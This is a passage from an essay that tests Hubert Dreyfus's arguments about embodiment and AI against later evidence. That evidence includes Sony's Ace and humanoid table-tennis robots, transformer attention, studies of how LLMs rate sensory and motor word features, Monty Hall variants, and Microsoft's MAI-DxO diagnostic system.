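Dreyfus preferred the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley who had recorded electrical activity in rabbits' olfactory bulbs, an early stage in the brain's processing of smell. When a hungry rabbit sniffs something that turns out to be good to eat, the connections between the cells active at the time grow stronger. Later, a whiff of the same thing sets off activity that spreads across the whole bulb and settles into a stable pattern. Freeman found that these patterns depended on what the smell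 had come to mean to the animal, and that learning a new smell changed the patterns for the old ones. Dreyfus saw this as a way for past experience to affect perception without a search through stored facts, and with the animal's needs involved from the start.

But Dreyfus thought a brain model was not enough. To find significant what people find significant, a computer would also need "a model of a body very much like ours", with human desires, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. This is far more than the minimal body Collins had in mind. It also changes the argument, because in 1967 Dreyfus had denied that a digital computer could reproduce a human body at all. Now he was describing what a computer model would have to include, and objecting that nobody could realistically supply so much detail. That may be true, but it is a judgment about how hard the engineering would be, and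 it applies most clearly to machines that are supposed to share human concerns.

### What would count as another kind of body

Susser accepted that a full artificial human was out of reach, and asked about other kinds of intelligence. Dogs and octopuses are intelligent and have very different bodies, but Dreyfus had described only the human body. Susser therefore needed a definition of "body" that did not mention hands or upright posture.

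Susser drew on the work of Mark Bickhard, a theorist of cognition. Some physical systems exist only while energy or matter flows through them. A candle flame, for example, helps to keep itself going by melting wax and drawing in fresh oxygen, but it can't switch to a different activity when conditions change. A bacterium can swim while it is moving towards more sugar and tumble when it is heading towards less. It detects which activity will keep it going and switches accordingly, an ability Bickhard calls recursive self-maintenance. Susser proposed that a system with this ability has a body, and that what it does is skilful coping in its simplest form.

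The 1967 paper left open why the concerns behind relevance must be bodily, and the proposal gives one answer. On Susser's account, things matter to a bacterium because it will cease to exist if it copes badly. A robot still exists after someone switches it off, so putting a computer in a humanoid frame would not give it a body in this sense. Susser also criticized attempts to capture embodiment in digital models, including Freeman's.

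It is less clear that a machine needs such a body to perform well. Susser argued that intelligence arises where a creature needs it, which is plausible as an account of evolution. But an engineer might still be able to get the same performance from a machine with nothing at stake, and table tennis is a good test case.

### Robots at the table

Dreyfus had doubted that a computer could calculate fast enough for ping-pong. Papert thought that whether a given arm could move fast enough was a routine technical problem. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* dates the first robot ping-pong competition to 1983. Later in that decade, about twenty years after Dreyfus raised his doubt, Russell Andersson of Bell Laboratories built a machine that could play against people on a reduced-size table. Its cameras tracked the ball, and its computer predicted the path, planned a stroke, and revised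 the plan while the ball was in flight.

Robots took much longer to play table tennis well. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) reports on 29 matches between a Google DeepMind robot and 29 people. The robot, which could not serve, won 45% of the matches. It beat every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones.

Ace, a robot from Sony's AI laboratory, went further by winning three of five matches against elite players in April 2025. heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* describes these players as having more than ten years' experience and training about 20 hours a week. Ace lost both of its matches against professionals that month and won one of two in December, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026)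 gives the scores of its best-of-three matches against eight more professionals from February to April 2026.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | 5 of 6 | No |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 2 of 2 | No |
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 3 of 3 | No |
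| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Ono (man) | 296 | 0 of 3 | No |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches, taking 13 of 14 against women but only 4 of 10 against men. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, lost to it twice, 11–6, 11–3 and 11–3, 11–7. She guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around fiftieth among men, whose stronger serves and power might break through its defence.

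Ace is an arm on rails. Robots with legs, which also have to keep their balance, are not yet as good. The humanoid in *HITTER* (2025) returned 24 of 26 thrown balls and kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person. In August 2026 twelve teams entered the first table-tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Zhang reported in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (2026) that a team led by Peking University won the final 2–0. Xinhua's *AI vs. AI* (2026) shows that by November two robots at a Shanghai trade fair had managed 142 consecutive shots. A long rally is an easier test than a match, because neither side is trying to win the point.

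### Do they calculate?

The robot Ace works only partly in the way Dreyfus had in mind. Its twelve sensors locate the ball in three-dimensional space and measure its spin, with a delay of about a hundredth of a second. Dreyfus thought people manage without this kind of explicit measurement. A neural network then controls the swing and can adjust it a thousand times a second. The network learned by reinforcement learning, which involves trying many actions and adjusting its weights to increase a numerical reward.

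The network in this control system trained in a simulator with explicit models of how the ball flies and bounces off the table and the racket. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) describes the system as working without "pre-programmed models", which is true of the network only during play. Dreyfus had expected the calculation to become unmanageable as engineers added joints. Ace has eight joints, but most of the computation happens during training, so each adjustment during a match takes only a fixed amount of arithmetic.

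For the professional matches, Sony's engineers added a reward for moving early to a place from which the arm could hit the ball with the most dexterity. This is close to Merleau-Ponty's maximum grasp. Hirano noticed the result, and said the robot seemed to be already waiting wherever she aimed. People may well find such a position by feel, but the network learned to reach it using the engineers' formula for what counts as a good one.

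Other teams divide the work differently. HITTER has a planner that predicts where the ball will go and a learned controller that moves the body to meet it. A team from Tsinghua University instead trained a single system end to end, according to *不到一个月从“小白”到“高手” 人形机器人这样打好乒乓球* (2026) in 北京日报 (Beijing Daily). Its captain said that this system was harder to train but could learn strokes that a layered design could not, such as a powerful backhand smash. The team had worked with the robot for less than a month and was eliminated before the semi-finals.

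All of these controllers run on digital hardware, so Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do in this game. His account of human skill may still be right, since nobody wrote down the finished strokes as rules. Playing the game well also did not require having needs. Ace does nothing to maintain itself in Susser's sense, and Hirano found it a difficult opponent partly because it could not be discouraged when it fell behind.

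### Away from the table

Table tennis leaves out much of what worried Dreyfus, because the ball is always what matters. The humanoids in Beijing also had help from ten cameras around the table, which tracked the ball in place of eyes of their own, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). 新京报's *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026) reports that the Hong Kong team that came second had already built a humanoid that could track the ball for itself outdoors, but the competition left that challenge for the following year. The same newspaper reported that the Peking University team had moved its methods from an arm on a rail to a humanoid in about ten days. Dreyfus had listed transfer from one organ of action to another among the functions of the body, but in this case engineers made the transfer.

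An unfamiliar home is a better test of relevance. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tried a model called π0.5 on wheeled, two-armed robots in homes that were not in its training data. The robots could tidy the kitchens and bedrooms, which the programs of Dreyfus's day could not do. But they could not open some drawers with unfamiliar handles, and sometimes a robot opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. The trouble with handles is a problem of bodily skill, while the repeated opening and closing is closer to the racehorse bet, because the robot could work the drawer but kept doing so when it no longer served the task.

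## What language models without bodies show

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. Many recent ones also learn from images and sound, but an LLM has no limbs or appetites. LLMs can test the 1967 argument in a way that robots cannot, because most of the tasks Dreyfus listed don't require limbs. These include taking dictation, translating and working out what is relevant to a bet.

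### Context without written rules

Most LLMs are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits a text into words and parts of words and gives each one a long list of numbers. At first "it" gets much the same numbers in every sentence. Then, layer after layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from the surrounding text. Take the sentences Dreyfus used against Lenat, in which Mary sees a dog in the window and presses her nose up against "it":

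1. From the current numbers for each word, the network calculates three further lists, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the query for "it" with the key of each word so far, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. This gives each word a score, s.
3. It turns the scores into shares that add up to one. A word's share is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) for all the words. If only three words counted, with scores of 2 for "window", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "Mary", their shares would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.
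4. It adds up the values in those proportions and uses the result to update the numbers for "it".

If Mary had wanted "it" instead, earlier layers would have mixed "wanted" into the numbers for "it". That would change the query, and "dog" could get the largest share. Real networks run many such comparisons side by side, and few are this easy to read. The network learns by predicting the next word over and over in a vast amount of text. Each time, a training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely, so no programmer writes a rule about noses and windows.

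Every step of a language model's computation is definite arithmetic on definite numbers, so Dreyfus's first premise still holds. But the rules are about numbers, not about noses or windows. Papert's sealed computer was meant to illustrate this difference.

Whether this counts as global anticipation depends on what Dreyfus meant by the term. The network gives every possible next word a probability without settling on one. A defender of Dreyfus could call this a long list of fully specified alternatives with a number beside each, which is a kind of anticipation he already allowed digital programs. In most LLMs, the whole also influences each part from only one side, because the numbers for a word depend only on what came before it. This is a design choice, and some transformers let words influence each other in both directions. If global anticipation is a task, these networks perform it for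 text. Their arithmetic doesn't show that they have the experience of anticipating, if that is what Dreyfus meant, but he would then need another reason to think the task requires the experience.

In 1988, well before LLMs, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart presented neural networks as a serious rival to symbolic AI in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They blamed the long neglect of networks partly on Papert, who with Marvin Minsky had published an influential attack on an early kind of network. The brothers wrote that if networks succeeded, they might show that people act intelligently without having a theory of the world. They granted that one can always describe a trained network as detecting very abstract features, but argued that teaching it one more association might change those features, so they would not be fixed features of the subject matter.

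The Dreyfus brothers were not optimistic, and suggested that neural networks might be "getting a deserved chance to fail". Their main worry was generalization. A network has to treat new cases like old ones of the same type, so it needs some standard for what counts as the same type. Number-sequence puzzles in intelligence tests have more than one possible continuation, and people agree on the answer because they share a sense of what is reasonable. A designer who limits the network to approved generalizations is supplying that sense for it. The brothers concluded that to learn humanlike associations from its own experience, a network would have to want and feel what people do, and would need "a humanlike body" that can move as people's bodies do and can be hurt.

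This makes the body relevant again, even for machines that don't use hand-written rules. But the brothers were contrasting a network that learns from its own experience with one whose trainer specifies the associations, and an LLM's main training fits neither description. The LLM is trained to predict text, and the right answer is whatever a person wrote next. The human sense of what is reasonable is already in the text, so nobody has to specify it or give the network a body to learn it.

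Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that attention can find what is relevant without an endless regress of rules, but denies that this answers Dreyfus. Drawing on Heidegger, Shakeri argues that the network calculates relevance as closeness between lists of numbers, and that nothing matters to it. In Shakeri's view, it can assign 60% confidence to one reading and 40% to another, but it cannot recognize that a situation calls for commitment. Shakeri may be right that nothing matters to a transformer, but Dreyfus predicted in 1967 that the machine would fail at the task, and Shakeri grants the engineering success. Shakeri also claims that AI systems cannot recognize category errors, which is easier to test. LLMs can write that a question makes no sense, so the claim needs an account of what else recognition requires.

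The claim that digital computers can't handle context has therefore failed, at least for text. It is still uncertain whether anyone could write down what a network has learned. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features. Some features in Google's Gemma models followed human categories such as "sensorimotor" and "social", and strengthening them made the models produce more words from those categories. A few readable features are far from a full description of a network. But if researchers could turn a whole network into features and rules about everyday things that worked as well as the network, Dreyfus would have been wrong about formalization too.

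### A bodily world in text

The Winograd Schema Challenge, which later became a standard test of common sense, uses pairs of sentences like those about Mary, in which a small change alters what a pronoun refers to. By 2019, language models with extra training on such sentences got more than 90% right. Machines can evidently find the answer without imagining themselves in Mary's place, though people may do it that way, as Dreyfus thought.

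Martin and Williams offer an explanation of how this is possible. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position from one of them came up, it checked which move the player had made, how strong the player was and how the game had ended, and gave a bonus to moves with a good record. Dreyfus had argued that experts cannot put their know-how into rules, but Deep Blue didn't need them to, because it used the moves that their know-how had produced. Martin and Williams call the stored games a "material sedimentation of human intelligence", and think ChatGPT uses human writing in much the same way.

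This is a gap in Dreyfus's argument, since he considered only rules that someone first had to formulate. But chess is a favourable case, because a written record of a game contains everything that matters to the game, whereas a description of silk leaves out how it feels. An LLM can learn about bodies only what people have put into words or what can be inferred from those words.

Harry Collins thinks LLMs mainly lack an upbringing among people. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepts that neural networks come much closer to human socialization than earlier programs did, because they are immersed in language. But children learn to speak, and learn that lying is wrong, in a family before they can read, and only later go to school and work. LLMs start with the internet, and people correct their behaviour afterwards. Collins thinks this explains why ChatGPT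 made things up so fluently. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books as his, but one apparently didn't exist and two had altered versions of other authors' titles. He suggests that a machine that understood speech and recognized objects well enough might one day get the equivalent of a childhood, which would require eyes and ears of some kind but mostly the company of people.

An experiment by Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, comes closer to Dreyfus's racehorse bet. It uses the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The contestant's box has a one-in-three chance of holding the car and the remaining box has a two-in-three chance, so anyone who wants the car should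 switch. Collins and Thorne set the game among the survivors of an apocalypse, where a contestant might well prefer a goat and should then keep the original box.

In April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave this version to 20 LLMs. All of them advised switching, and the few that mentioned the apocalypse treated it as irrelevant. Fourteen people also replied. Collins and Thorne discarded four of their replies, and the other ten all raised the possibility that a goat was now worth more than a car. Several mentioned milk or meat.

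The comparison was not quite fair. The people had first heard an explanation of the original puzzle, which may have led them to look for what was different. Two of the discarded replies gave no reasons, so the remaining ten came from people willing to explain their answers. It is also doubtful that the models failed because they had no bodies. The people did not have to be hungry to know that survivors need food, and that fact appears in many books. Collins and Thorne suggest that a famous solution can make a model overlook the details of a question. They cite GPT-4o, which gave a cat a 50% chance of being alive after Schrödinger's experiment, even though the cat in the question was already dead when it went into the box.

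Collins and Thorne expected LLMs to pass the apocalypse version within a year or two, because people would have written about the puzzle. ChatGPT failed a version with glass doors in 2023 but later solved it, which they attribute to humans becoming cleverer rather than to any improvement in the machine. However, ChatGPT also solved a version in which Collins kept the doors opaque and had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did this "remains a puzzle". New models passing the apocalypse version would prove little either way. A better test would use many new, unpublished puzzles and give people and machines the same instructions.

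Other researchers have tested whether models' lack of a body shows in what they know about words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four LLMs rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales had no direct link to a sense or movement, such as how exciting a thing is. Others measured how much people experience a thing through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body. The researchers counted a model as matching people when they found no credible evidence that it agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

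| Kind of scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor (7 scales) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory (6 scales) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor (5 scales) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The totals are roughly what Dreyfus would have predicted, except for GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely connected with vision, and the strength of that connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. When Gemini, which was also trained on images, was compared with the text-only PaLM, the figure was 26%. These pairs of models differed in other ways too, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of the images. GPT-4 has no sense of touch, but on the scale for how much people experience things by touching them, its ratings matched individual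 people's more closely than those people's ratings matched each other.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. The match between its overall pattern of sensory and motor ratings and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. Extra training on Dutch ratings of the senses alone also improved its English ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. So a model can learn much of what it lacks from numerical ratings, although people with bodies had to supply them. Before this training, its ratings for vision had no useful relation to human ones even though GPT-4o-mini can process images, so the ability to process images is evidently not enough to produce humanlike ratings.

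Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On ratings, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76 with people, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. The researchers also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", and sorted the answers into kinds. On this task, no model scored above 0.37, against a ceiling of more than 0.9, and size didn't reliably help. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer feelings and inner states. They can say how emotional a word is when asked, but they bring up emotion less often on their own.

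Dreyfus's view predicts a gap of this kind, but the gap matters for the 1967 argument only if it makes a machine worse at something. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* sensibly proposes that if tests find no measurable difference between grounded and ungrounded systems, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question at hand. The cleanest test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without images, touch or a robot's movements, and compare them on unfamiliar everyday problems.

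### Performance and intelligence

Dreyfus was wrong about dictation. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported a system that got about 6% of the words wrong when transcribing recorded telephone conversations, roughly the same as professional transcribers. Phones now routinely turn speech into text.

Dreyfus was also wrong about recognizing everyday objects, though computers took longer to do this well. By 2015 a network could sort photographs into a thousand categories with slightly fewer errors than a trained person had made. Distorted pictures, which Dreyfus had singled out, remained hard for several more years. In 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that the best networks matched or beat people on most of their tests with distorted or unusual images. None of these networks uses a list of traits written by a person.

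Ill-defined problems are harder to score. LLMs now handle riddles, everyday conversation and context-dependent translation, all of which the 1965 report called intractable, though they still make odd mistakes. Medical diagnosis is a good test of the problem of relevance because a doctor has to decide what to ask. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by choosing its own questions and tests. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), one model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, another picks up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the costs and check the reasoning.

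One patient kept falling and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve damage, ordered several tests and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gums and teeth to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It identified scurvy as a possible cause and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed it. The lack of fruit, like the death of the jockey's mother, was a fact from another part of life that turned out to matter.

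Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that physicians scored 36% when they could look things up and 22% when they couldn't. On emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, and in a real hospital specialists would usually take over such difficult cases. The study was also a simulation, and *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that it did not establish what would happen to patients.

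Even so, MAI-DxO's result goes against what Dreyfus concluded from the racehorse bet, because the system left out most of the possibly relevant facts and still did better than the physicians. But each case had a known answer, and medical books already connect scurvy with fruit, whereas no racing guide connects a jockey with an obituary. Problems where nobody can say beforehand what a good answer would be, such as how to comfort the jockey, remain harder to score. Engineers also wrote the instruction to look for contrary evidence, so they determined part of how the system selected relevant facts.

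A critic can accept all these results and still deny that the machines are intelligent. In the 2023 paper "Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?", David Chalmers argued that there could be a pure thinker, a being that thinks without any senses. He concluded that a lack of senses does not by itself show that LLMs cannot think, though this does not mean that they do. Collins asked how many senses one could remove, and Chalmers's answer is all of them. However, the idea is most convincing for subjects like arithmetic, and less so for things we know through the senses, such as milk and silk, which were Dreyfus's best examples.

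In "Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use", Christoph Durt, Tom Froese and Thomas Fuchs argued from an embodied view that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, which LLMs can model statistically without modelling people's minds. Written words are only one part of how people use language, which also involves experience and dealings with others. *Language writ large* likewise suggests that some of the coherence of LLMs comes from constraints in language itself.

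Durt, Froese and Fuchs can explain good performance without attributing a mind to the machine, so another high score would not refute them. A failure would not refute Chalmers either, because he made no claim about how well today's models perform. Evidence about what happens inside the models might help more, for example by showing whether they use a general model of a situation or only patterns in how people describe it. In 1967 Dreyfus argued from tasks he thought machines would fail at, but in his reply to Williams he made concepts such as wanting a condition of intelligence, however well a machine performs. LLMs are strong evidence against the first argument. The second depends on whether a machine can acquire the concept of wanting by learning how people talk about it, or must want something itself.
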